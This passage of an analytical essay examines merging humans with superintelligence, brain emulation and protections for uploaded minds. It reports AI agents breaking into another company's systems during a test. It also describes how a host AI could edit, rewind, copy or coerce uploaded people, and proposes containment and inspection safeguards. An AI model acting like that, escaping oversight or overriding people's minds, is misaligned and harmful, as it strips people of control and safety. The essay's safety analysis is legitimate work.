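The founders' published reasons concern imagination and experience more than control. Alex Blania, a co-founder, told Core Memory that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make AI meaningful to people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most tasks.) Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes an expectation in Silicon Valley that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. It would be odd to describe people as in control if they had to get an implant to stay employable, even if the implant let them keep pace with AI.

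OpenAI also expects these interfaces to need AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. But an AI that fills in the missing parts of a request has some influence over what the person ends up asking for.

### The monkey brain and the computer

Musk's best argument for optimism is a comparison with the brain. In the podcast, he describes a human brain as a monkey brain with a computer stuck to it. The monkey brain is the limbic system, which he treats as the source of urges such as hunger and anger, and the computer is the cortex. Although the cortex is vastly more intelligent, it spends much of its time trying to satisfy the limbic system. Musk suggests that a digital superintelligence could be a third layer, coexisting peacefully with the other two.

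The neuroscience is rough, but the comparison does offer a real case of something simple steering something clever. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can leave the other or reproduce without it. A superintelligence could run and copy itself without Ada. Over millions of years, natural selection also removed animals in which the arrangement went wrong, while engineers might not get many attempts.

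Musk's own example of the cortex at work is the "truly stupendous" amount of thinking people have devoted to sex without procreation. The cortex found ways to satisfy the urge while avoiding reproduction, the reason the urge evolved. A superintelligence might likewise keep people pleased while ignoring what they wanted to achieve.

More recently, Musk has emphasised the speed of the connection. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news item, reports an interview in which he said that people communicate at most at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. He said that even a friendly AI would find talking to people like talking to a tree, and argued that any technology that speeds up human communication will better align humans and machines.

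He is partly right. An AI that could read more of someone's preferences would make fewer honest mistakes about them. But good con artists understand their victims very well, and a fast connection would not make an AI care about what it learns. The connection would also carry influence in both directions. Altman argued in his essay that the merge had already begun, citing phones that "tell us what to do", feeds that determine how people feel, and his own difficulty in resisting the algorithms. If that is what merging is like, it weakens human control.

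### Whose values would go in?

When each side's influence matched its share of the processing, Ada moved almost all the way to the superintelligence's position on the earlier scale of caution. Engineers could avoid this by giving her values extra weight, or the final say. But they would then face the alignment problem again, because they would have to make a far more intelligent system defer reliably to a slower and less knowledgeable part of itself. Any solution should also work for a separate superintelligence that took Ada's instructions from a keyboard. Without a solution, fusion would give a misaligned system direct access to her memories and judgement.

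Fusion might still help if engineers had solved part of the problem and could build a system that sincerely tried to do what people want but often misunderstood them. An emulated brain would be a very detailed guide, which the system could consult about cases nobody had thought to mention. But the system could consult Ada without fusing with her. A linked mind could give the same advice and still be able to disconnect.

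Altman's argument about two species is also weaker than it seems, because humans have fought each other for dominance throughout history despite being one species. Merging humans and AI into a single kind of being therefore wouldn't guarantee cooperation. Merged people would have to get along with one another, with any AI systems that stayed separate, and with everyone who had declined to merge.

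People who declined fusion might lose control to those who accepted it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even Altman's good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. That is too strong if posthumans count as humanity's continuation, or if some people stay as they are. But fusion would at best keep posthumans in control, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. The same worry applies to Czarnecki's enhanced humans. Voters can replace a minister who performs badly, but they would have trouble replacing someone whose mind had become part of the superintelligence.

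### Waiting for Ada

Even if Ada's values carried weight, her speed would be a problem. Suppose a project would take a year if all the work went at human speed. Ada does 5% of the steps at that speed, and the superintelligence does the other 95% a thousand times faster. If every step is equally long and the steps happen one after another, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 19.6.

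Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law. The thousandfold advantage shrinks to about twentyfold because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for Ada.

| Ada's share of the steps | Overall speed-up | Time for the one-year project | Share of that time spent on Ada's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 19 days | 98% |
| 1% | 91 times | 4 days | 91% |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 18 hours | 50% |
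| None | 1,000 times | 9 hours | 0% |

A rival that left people out would finish about 50 times sooner than the team in the first row. Anyone who competes with that rival, in business or in war, has a strong reason to cut Ada's share of the work, first to 1% and then to nothing. That reason holds even if nobody dislikes her or wants to take control away from humans, because her share takes most of the time.

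Speeding Ada up would help a great deal. The chips that hold an emulation in memory might run it at up to 18 times normal speed, which would make the team in the first row about 270 times as fast as unaided humans. The argument that fusion would let humans keep pace with AI is therefore much stronger for uploads than for living people with implants. But if the superintelligence could do Ada's steps better than she could, including her would make the results worse, however fast she ran.

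Ada could instead give up routine steps and keep the important decisions. A company's directors meet a few times a year and still direct thousands of employees. She could set the goals, approve major changes and inspect a random sample of the work, which might take almost no time. But she would know only what was in the system's reports, so her authority would depend on how honest those reports were and how well the system followed her instructions between reviews. Neuralink's tests with the Grok agent already divide work this way on a small scale. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* reports that users call up the agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink".

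### The record in chess

Chess provides the best-known evidence about whether people can stay useful beside machines that outperform them. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an open online tournament of this kind against a field that included grandmasters with their own machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

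The advantage lasted for some time. Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016) reports that human–computer teams won 53 games in a 2014 tournament, while programs playing alone won 42. Chess programs have since become much stronger and such tournaments have become rare, so there is little recent evidence. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw. This suggests the human adds little, but perfect chess is probably a draw, so a small contribution would be hard to detect.

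In chess, people remained useful for well over a decade after machines overtook them. A similar period in science or engineering would be valuable, though it might be much shorter if AI improved faster than chess programs did. But chess provides very little evidence about control, because human players and chess programs share the goal of checkmating the opponent's king, so people have never had to stop a program from pursuing a different goal.

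### Would a human part make the system safe?

In their dialogue, mishka and Helm-Burger consider crudely joining people to AI and asking the resulting team to work on AI safety. This could be done soon, whereas digital humans will take a long time. The plan is tempting because the team might be powerful and would be partly human.

Helm-Burger doesn't trust the human part to make the team safe. Since such a system would grow mainly through its AI side, the human share would keep shrinking. If the two sides started equal and each upgrade doubled the AI, ten upgrades would reduce the human share to about a thousandth. He also thinks good human behaviour is fragile. Someone who has been decent all her life has never had a superhuman mind attached, so her past behaviour may be a poor guide to what she would do with one.

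Bad actors could also subvert a joint system by retraining the AI or by persuading, brainwashing or torturing the person. Helm-Burger would therefore apply the precautions he wants for powerful AI to any human–AI team. He wants its overseers to confine it, stop it from copying itself or gathering resources, and forbid it to modify itself or build new AI systems. He also wants people without AI enhancements to check its findings before anyone relies on them.

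mishka accepts most of this but thinks the research is worth doing. On mishka's view, AI safety is too hard for people to tackle without AI, so human–AI teams will have to do much of the work anyway. The reversible links that mishka favours would at least let people take breaks from the machine. mishka also doubts that anyone can check every finding in full, and hopes that computer scientists will devise methods in the spirit of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm that a claim is true without seeing the information behind it. Helm-Burger agrees that the degree of checking should depend on the risk, since he thinks there is too little time for maximum caution.

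This is a reasonable case for experiments with reversible links, but it gives little support to fusion. The safety in mishka's proposal comes from being able to disconnect and from checks by outsiders. Fusion would remove the option to disconnect and make outside checks harder. Links without surgery are also still slow, so for now a team using them might not achieve much more than a good researcher with a keyboard.

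### Building emulations first

Some people who want digital humans oppose merging. In *A path to human autonomy*, Helm-Burger says that merging "implies a compromise" and urges people to become digital beings "with our human values fully intact". He proposes keeping AI as an obedient tool while researchers carefully develop digital people, who would then get a head start on improving themselves. A rogue AI that appeared later would have to catch up with defenders who could also copy themselves and run at superhuman speeds.

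This differs from the keep-pace argument because a merged human relies on a superintelligence from the start, whereas Helm-Burger's digital people are supposed to be able to resist one. If they could, nobody would have to entrust their own mind to an alien one.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised two objections to speeding up brain emulation. First, research on copying brains might reveal enough about how they work for someone to build a brain-like AI before emulation succeeds, and such an AI could be harder to make safe than one designed from clear principles. Second, even if emulations came first, the world would still have to get through the arrival of superhuman AI later, so it would face two dangerous transitions. The emulations might handle the second transition better than we would because they could think faster, but they would have less calendar time to do it.

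Helm-Burger's plan also depends on delay. He favours bringing the leading AI laboratories under government control and thinks this might gain "a couple of years, maybe even three". He expects the first complete synapse-level scan of a human brain by the mid-2030s, with a working emulation perhaps a couple of years later. A three-year delay would help only if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time as emulation. He thinks researchers might build digital people without copying anyone's brain, which could be quicker. In his dialogue with mishka, he accepts that digital humans will probably come too late for the most dangerous period, and advises funders to put AI safety first.

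### Competition among digital minds

Even if digital people arrive in time and begin with ordinary human values, they could later lose those values by competing with one another.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines uploads that can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. An upload can get more work done by buying a better module for arithmetic, or by replacing its own planning or judgement of people. If each replacement earns more than it costs, uploads that refuse will be outcompeted, and eventually the economy may consist of efficient modules with nobody inside who enjoys anything. Ada's fusion could follow the same path, with the superintelligence supplying all the modules.

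Bostrom also describes a milder outcome in which the competitors stay conscious but give up everything that doesn't help them compete. Humour, friendship and play survive among humans partly because they once helped people find mates and allies. An upload that copied itself wouldn't need a mate, and it might prove its abilities with a certificate instead of humour.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar result without anyone's mind being edited. He describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", that employers can copy cheaply. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Wages fall close to the cost of the hardware each em needs, and many copies exist only long enough to finish one task. Helm-Burger's ban on editing simulated neurons would not prevent this, because employers would make more copies of whoever was already most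 willing to work. Hanson is fairly relaxed about this world and thinks its inhabitants would often find their lives worth living.

Carl Shulman's "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms" (2010) considers how copies of a mind would treat one another. A thousand copies of Ada would share her values, so one might willingly shut down if that helped the rest achieve their common goals. The copies could also trust one another, because they would know exactly how each of them thinks. Together, these traits would give them a large advantage over ordinary companies and armies. Shulman calls such groups superorganisms and warns that they could override human values, but he also thinks their ability to cooperate could help solve global problems.

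That second possibility matters because the main reply to all these arguments is that competitors could coordinate. Bostrom thinks a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could restrain competition. It might be a world government, a dominant AI or a set of rules that everyone can enforce. It could tax the most ruthless competitors, protect people who kept their hobbies, and limit how fast anyone could copy themselves. A superorganism might be able to create such an order, but the order would reflect the superorganism's values, which others might not like.

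Coordination is a good answer in principle, since competition removes valuable traits only when nobody can agree to protect them. Altman also called for worldwide coordination in his 2017 essay, and warned that it "doesn't happen quickly". But an agreement strong enough to stop people from cutting Ada out of the project could also slow down AI, and then the world would have less need of fusion for safety. Helm-Burger replies that delay never lasts, so people should use the time to become something that can cope when the delay ends. This argument is the best remaining reason to want some kind of digital humanity, though it supports careful emulation at least as well as it supports fusion.

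### Which will come first?

Musk said in the podcast that he wanted a brain interface "before the singularity, or at least not long after it". Given the forecasts, that timing looks difficult to meet.

| Source | Advanced AI | Merger or human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI around 2029 | Brains linked to the cloud in the 2030s; merger around 2045 |
| Helm-Burger | AI that beats the average human at nearly all computer tasks, very likely within 15 years of his essay and possibly within 5 | Complete human brain scan by the mid-2030s; emulation perhaps a couple of years later |
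| Merge Labs | No date given | A high-bandwidth interface in "decades rather than years" |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | Not asked | Human emulation in 2125, on the median estimate |

Kurzweil expects human-level AI about 16 years before the merger, according to the dates in Fortune (2026). He expects brains to start connecting to the cloud during that gap, but AI could change a great deal in a few years. Altman's position is stranger, because he co-founded a company that plans in decades but was already talking in July 2026 about what comes after superintelligence. Fortune quotes him as saying it was the first time in more than a decade that he had thought about "the next thing". Both positions could be sensible if the interface is meant for people who live alongside superintelligence, but it would then have little to do with making superintelligence safe when it first appears.

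Measured trends also suggest that AI is advancing faster than brain emulation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can finish half the time, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. In a 2025 paper, it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and systems released since the paper can finish far longer tasks than the best ones it tested. Between the worm connectome of 1986 and the fly connectome of 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete adult connectome doubled about every four years. At that pace, a human connectome would be finished early in the next century. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and falling costs may well speed up the work, but even at a much faster pace, emulation would remain well behind AI.

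It is also uncertain when superintelligence will arrive. Software that does long tasks may still lack something that superintelligence needs, and progress could stall for technical or political reasons. If it stalled for 50 years, emulation might catch up, and the proposals to build emulations first would be worth reconsidering. AI might also speed up neuroscience before becoming superintelligent, which would narrow the gap. But this would only help if AI could solve brain emulation before it could design its own successors, or if people stopped it from designing them.

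Controlling AI is already a problem. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and nobody could have prevented it by merging with them. If superintelligence comes before the technology for fusion, its makers will have to make it safe by other means. A safe superintelligence might then work out within a few years how to scan a brain, translate its signals and join Ada to itself. But Hudson (2017) remarked in a reply to Altman's essay that the merge assumes the machines "will want to bring us with them". An aligned superintelligence could offer people fusion, but a misaligned one would have no reason to offer it on terms they should accept.

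## What would protect a mind that runs inside a superintelligence?

A person who moves into a superintelligence becomes a program on a computer that she doesn't control. Anyone with access to that computer could erase or change her mental states, as Sandberg warned in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), and could copy her without her knowledge. The superintelligence hosting her would have the most access.

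| The host could | For Ada, this might mean | Could she tell from inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Read her | It looks up any memory, mood or intention | No, unless it acts on what it finds |
| Pause or slow her | A century passes outside while she finishes a sentence | Only if she can check an honest outside clock |
| Copy her | A second Ada does unpaid work somewhere else | The original couldn't; the copy might work it out |
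| Rewind her | She has a conversation again without remembering the first time | No |
| Edit her | She loses a memory, or starts to want something new | Rarely, and perhaps never |
| Run her in misery | Her simulated body hurts and she can't leave the room | Yes, until the host deletes the memory |
| Delete her | Her life ends without warning | No |

Even the milder powers could do great harm. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. Without that right, a host could slow Ada down to save electricity, and her sister could grow old and die in what felt to Ada like a month.

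### Why editing is so hard to notice

Reading and copying leave no trace in Ada's mind either, but other evidence could convince her that they had happened. If a second Ada called her and described their mother's kitchen, she would know that somebody had copied her. Editing is worse because it can change the judgement she would use to weigh the evidence.

Suppose Ada plans to leave the host in March. In February the host removes her wish to leave and gives her a memory of changing her mind after a talk with her sister. Her sister says they never had this talk, but Ada remembers it vividly and people often forget conversations, so she concludes that her sister has forgotten. Her diary doesn't help, because the host stores it and has changed it too. If she still seems uneasy, the host can make her a less suspicious person.

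Ada could also trap herself by editing her own motives, as Helm-Burger feared. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that the new motives would persist, because the changed person would no longer want to change back.

A host that never edited Ada could still get almost any answer out of her by rewinding. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines an attacker who saves a snapshot of him and tries a billion different inputs until one gets the desired response. Far fewer might do. If each new way of asking has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting Ada's consent, the chance of at least one "yes" in 5,000 attempts is

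1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The host could then delete the 4,999 or so other attempts and show an inspector a recording of Ada agreeing freely.

### Suffering that someone can copy

Ethicists usually worry about emulated animals first, since researchers will probably build those before emulated people. BioEdge reports that Sandberg proposes treating an emulation as if it might think and feel whatever the original could. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes an example from his paper, that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

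Following this cautious rule could be expensive. Sandberg considers an emulated person who develops a severe mental illness. He argues that if doctors may not let a biological patient in the same condition die, nobody may switch off the emulation either. MercatorNet quotes his worry that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Unlike a biological patient, though, an emulation could be paused to wait for a cure. And if emulations turn out not to be conscious, society would be paying to care for patients who experience nothing.

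Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a different danger, which he called "mind crime". A superintelligence might create conscious beings within its own thoughts and then mistreat or discard them. It could do this without being cruel, for example to predict how Ada will react to some news. It might simulate her in such detail that the simulation is conscious, frighten it, note the result and delete it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that rules to protect digital minds may have to cover what happens within an AI's private thoughts. They would allow a contented digital actor to play a character in pain, as human actors do, unless the character becomes a separate mind inside the actor and really suffers.

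Computers could also multiply and prolong suffering. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, a hundred copies of Ada running at ten times normal speed would live through

100 × 10 = 1,000 years

of misery in a single calendar year. An inspector who found them after one weekend would already be too late to prevent more than five years of it. Some philosophers doubt that exact duplicates add anything. But that would be little comfort here, because the copies would soon have different thoughts.

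The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed on whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. They expected the number of these minds to grow quickly, with a median estimate that the minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. They also expected the public to underestimate that capacity. These forecasts assumed that the first digital mind would be an AI system, not an upload, but a society that ignored one kind would probably be slow to protect the other.

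### Why would a superintelligence keep human minds?

A host has practical reasons to get rid of its residents. It could run something more useful on their chips and still keep a stored record of each person in case it needed one. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population also destroys the country's economic production, whereas an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds but leaves the hardware intact takes over their production.

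The most obvious reason for the superintelligence to keep the residents is that its makers told it to. This protection depends on both alignment and the makers. A company's perfectly obedient superintelligence would switch Ada off if the company told it to stop running people who hadn't paid.

Another reason is that human minds might need very few resources to run. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways of dividing the world's future resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the most total well-being, the third option is 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that it might also be more than 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because the total resources would be astronomically large.

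Suppose that a superintelligence used a terawatt of power, more than a quarter of the world's current average electricity supply, and gave 0.01% of that power to uploads. Those 100 megawatts would run between 11 and 22 people at the earlier estimate of 4.5 to 9 megawatts each. The argument therefore works only if the superintelligence has far more resources or emulations are much more efficient. The superintelligence must also care about people at least slightly. If it placed no value on Ada's life, it would have no reason to devote even a trivial amount of its resources to her.

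A superintelligence might also find people interesting. *Closer to One* (amelia, 2025), a short pseudonymous post on LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence would benefit from helping people to digitise their minds and merge with it. In amelia's view, it would gain their memories and understand them, instead of guessing from what they chose to disclose. amelia wants people to be free to refuse and still supports efforts to stop such a system from emerging.

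The value of information about humans is one of the few arguments for keeping people that could apply to a misaligned superintelligence, since almost any goal is easier to pursue with better information about them. But if information was all the superintelligence wanted, it could scan people without their consent and extract what was useful. It would then have no reason to keep their minds running. The information would also become less valuable once humans no longer had any power over what happened.

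amelia also compares merging to evolution. Modern humans didn't simply outcompete the Neanderthals, the post argues, because 20–40% of the Neanderthal genome survives in small pieces scattered among living people, and nobody feels an "inner Neanderthal" trapped inside them. The comparison is apt, but not reassuring. The genes survived while the Neanderthals died out, and a superintelligence could preserve Ada's memories in much the same way.

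Humans might instead make an agreement with the superintelligence while they still had something to offer or withhold. They could, for example, promise it resources in return for lasting protection of the minds inside it. Unlike the makers' instructions, an agreement could bind a system with quite different goals, if someone could punish it for cheating. Once it was much stronger than humans, only another powerful AI could do that.

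Bostrom and Shulman suggest building "treaty bots", AI systems designed to enforce a particular agreement. The less technically capable side should design the bot and let the more capable side inspect it, because otherwise the more capable side could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Humans would be the less capable side here, so they would have to build a bot strong enough to restrain a superintelligence, and they would have to align that bot first.

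### What each safeguard could do

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition of vulnerability that helps compare the safeguards. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Each condition comes in degrees, so Ada would be less vulnerable if she needed less from the host, if she had other suppliers, or if others could hold the host to rules.

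| Safeguard | Which of the host's powers it limits | What it costs | Does it survive full fusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | All of them, if the host can't break in | Thousands of chips, a power supply and someone to guard them | No; the two minds share processors and memory |
| Computing on encrypted data | Reading and editing; with a trusted counter, also copying and rewinding | A slowdown that might be twofold or ten-thousandfold | No; the host must be able to read her memories to use them |
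| Backups held by others | Deletion; they also help to reveal edits | 65 to 130 large hard disks per copy, and more people who could misuse one | Only as a record of Ada before the fusion |
| Guaranteed exit | All of them, while she still wants to leave | Hardware kept ready elsewhere | No; she can't leave intact |
| Outside inspection | Editing, secret copies and misery | Some privacy, and inspectors able to understand the host | Partly; inspectors might not know which parts were Ada's |
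| Legal rights | All of them, through the threat of punishment | Courts, enforcement and public support | Doubtful; the law would need a separate person to protect |

Separate hardware would be the most complete protection. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, says that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because "it is in a sense their physical bodies". On separate hardware, Ada could talk to a superintelligence in another building, as living people talk to AI systems today. But her computer would need to be secure, and a superintelligence might be very good at breaking into computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation software openly would probably make it safer if computers could be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable.

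### Scrambling the program

Christiano asks how someone could stay safe on hardware that an enemy controls. He would combine the digital person with a small virtual home that the person fully controls. He would then apply indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that others can run it without learning how it works. The scrambled program would encrypt and sign its own memory after every step. If the host changed anything directly, the signature would no longer match and the program wouldn't run.

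Christiano puts the method's current slowdown closer to a factor of 10 billion than a factor of 10. At 10 billion, one second of Ada's thoughts would take more than 300 years. Most of the work could use a kind of encryption that needs less computation, which he guesses might eventually slow her down by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He wouldn't be surprised if cleverer methods reduced that to 2, but he also finds 10,000 plausible. If Ada's chips drew 4.5 megawatts and electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour, then at a factor of 1,000 the electricity for each day she experienced would cost about $11 million.

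Even perfect scrambling would not stop the host from running many copies of Ada, rewinding her or killing her. To prevent the first two, Christiano adds a small tamper-proof device that numbers and signs each input. Ada's program rejects any input without the next number, so nobody can rewind her to Tuesday and ask a question differently. He also sketches a version that uses a quantum computer instead of a trusted device, and gives it at least an 85% chance of working.

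The numbering makes backups much less useful. A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* points out that restoring Ada from a backup is a kind of rewinding, which the device exists to prevent. Her rescuers would have to feed the backup every input she had received since it was made, in the same order and with the original signatures. A hostile host probably wouldn't hand over these signed inputs.

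The same commenter compares retreating to one's virtual home to solitary confinement, because the host still controls every connection to the outside. Someone replies that a host who can't exploit Ada has no reason to run her, and that not being run is better than being tortured. That is true, but such a host also has no reason to keep her. Participants in the discussion treat the scheme more as a cryptography puzzle than as a practical plan, and their "plan A" is physical control of one's own hardware.

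Encryption has a further weakness against a superintelligence. The host could use Ada's replies to its messages to train an imitation that predicts what she would do. Once the imitation was good enough, the host could test arguments on it until it found one that would persuade the real Ada to give up her key.

### Backups and a way out

Backups in several countries would make Ada much harder to destroy. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a legal argument that if a company run by an algorithm had copies in three jurisdictions, a court order against one copy would not affect the others. Similarly, if a host deleted Ada in one country, her backups elsewhere would remain.

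Deleting a mind may also be less bad if a backup survives. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers deleting an emulated brain and suggests that the moral status of emulations could differ from ours. If a copy from yesterday survives, deleting today's Ada may be more like giving her a day's amnesia than killing her. But anyone who thinks a backup is a different person will disagree.

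Anyone who holds a backup of Ada could also run it and do anything to her that the host could. The holders could encrypt the backup and split the key among five of them, so that any three could restore Ada but no single holder could abuse her.

Backups could also help with editing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. The Ada of January could meet the Ada of February and ask why she no longer wants to leave. This works only if the earlier version is stored and run where the host can't reach it. For slow changes, that version should date from before she moved in, because last year's Ada might already have changed enough to find this year's changes reasonable. The method also raises a moral problem. Each time someone wakes the earlier Ada, she is a person with her own wish to go on living, and somebody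 has to decide whether to pause her again.

Chomanski trusts the freedom to leave more than official protection. He worries that companies would capture any agency that licensed the makers of emulations, and he cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He wants emulated people to be able to choose among competing protection companies, or even among countries that want their taxes, so that a company that treated Ada badly would lose her as a customer.

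The proposal assumes that Ada can earn a living, but her work might be worth almost nothing compared with a superintelligence's, and nobody would compete for a customer with no money. The protection companies would also need hardware and security that the superintelligence didn't control. And Ada would have to want to leave. A host that was free to edit its residents could remove that desire, and so keep them all while still allowing them to go. The right to leave would therefore work best if an outside trustee, or an earlier version of Ada, could use it on her behalf.

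### Who would inspect the host?

Bostrom and Shulman compare the inspectors that digital minds would need with the services that protect children from abuse. They propose a digital inspector with full access to a private computer. It would report any crime it found and then erase its memory of everything else, so Ada would keep most of her privacy. Its program could be public, so that both sides could check how it works.

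The inspector would have to examine the real machine, not a display the host had prepared. It would also have to understand a system more intelligent than its own designers. Simple checks, such as comparing the host's electricity use with the number of minds it admits to running, might reveal hidden copies, but they would not reveal that the host had changed Ada's mind about leaving.

Chomanski tells a story that shows how much depends on the character of whoever is in charge. A genie offers Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, but will put a device in the child's brain that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what is right, but clearly not in a world of sadists. In the real world, it depends on what would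 stop him from abusing the button. An aligned superintelligence would be like the Balthasar of the first world, and Ada would need few safeguards against it. If the superintelligence were misaligned, most of the safeguards would have to work against something cleverer than the people who designed them. Safeguards would be most useful with a host that was roughly aligned but made mistakes, or one whose human owners gave it bad orders.

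### Do brain-data laws cover an upload?

Several American states now protect "neural data", mainly because companies sell headbands and earbuds that measure brain activity. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont as states that protect it to some extent. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed another law, AB 1883, which will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data from January 2027, except for safety and some federal purposes. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $500 per violation.

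AB 1883 defines neural data as information from measuring "the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system". Colorado's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, is similar but refers to an "individual". According to Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy*, an Illinois bill, HB 2984, would use nearly the same words and let people sue. The bill had not become law by August 2026.

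This wording would probably cover recordings of Ada's neurons made while she was alive, at least in the settings that each law regulates. It fits badly with a scan of her preserved brain, because the scan measures structure and a dead brain has no activity. Colorado also protects a wider class of "biological data", but only if someone uses or intends to use it to identify a person. Once the upload is running, a court would have to decide whether simulated neurons are a nervous system and whether the upload is an "individual" or an "employee". The definitions were not written for running uploads, and an ordinary reading would exclude them.

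Even a generous court could give Ada only a privacy right. These privacy laws protect a person from misuse of a record, and the upload might be the record rather than the person. California's SB 923 extends consumers' right to have a business delete their personal information to anything it collected "from or about" them, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). If a harmless scan left the original Ada alive and a court treated her upload as information about her, she might be able to have it deleted.

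### Would an upload count as an AI?

Other bills would deny legal personhood to AI. Ohio's HB 469 would label AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts, running companies or marrying, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. A Missouri bill had similar terms when a Senate committee heard it in March 2026. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the bill would also make owners or users responsible for harm that an AI causes. This rule would not protect an AI from harm by its owner.

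Measures to prohibit AI personhood have passed or been proposed in Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). The sponsor of Oklahoma's version said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Most of Oklahoma's AI bills stalled that session (Eger, 2026, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*). A Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September 2026 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

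The sponsors mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents and crimes, and to settle the status of chatbots that people treat as partners. Whether the bills would apply to Ada depends on how they define AI. AB 1883, which isn't about personhood, defines it as a machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect "physical or virtual environments". An upload fits this definition. If a state combined a similar definition with a ban on AI personhood, Ada would have no legal standing, however faithfully the engineers had copied her brain.

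Her lawyer could argue that she is a human being who has changed her body, not an artificial intelligence. The argument would be hard to win, because a scan that destroyed her brain would almost certainly have made her legally dead. Her property would have gone to her heirs, and the upload would at first be software that belonged to someone else.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This principle would help Ada, but they don't conclude that the law should treat the two beings identically. For example, if anyone could make a million copies of a loyal supporter, giving each copy a vote would let the richest candidate win every election. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within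 a decade of the first digital mind, but little for full civil rights. Caviola and Saad knew of no government that had a plan for digital minds.

Someone who wanted to be uploaded would therefore do best to arrange her protection beforehand. Chomanski notes that if uploading preserves the person, people could sign contracts with protection agencies before the procedure. Ada could also set up a trust while she is alive and legally a person. Human trustees could own her hardware, hold her backups and sue a host that broke its agreement. But if the host tortured her, the trustees might have to sue for property damage.

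## Would such an existence be worth choosing?

Ada might prefer to stay as she is even if the upload would be conscious, it would be her, and its host would treat her decently. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) gives the best-known argument that she would be missing something. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society, and asks only how good a posthuman life could be for the person living it.

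### More of what people already want

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being that far exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology in at least one of three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and jokes), and feeling. He claims that some posthuman lives would be extremely good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive.

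Bostrom starts with changes that anyone can judge. He imagines a woman whose bad knee heals, who begins to understand difficult material, and who hears layers in music that she had always missed. She watches less television and joins a jazz band. After her 170th birthday, she plays a game that combines dance, humour and faculties nobody has today, and it is more fun than anything in her first hundred years. If the early changes were improvements, Bostrom thinks it would be odd for improvement to stop exactly where present human ability does.

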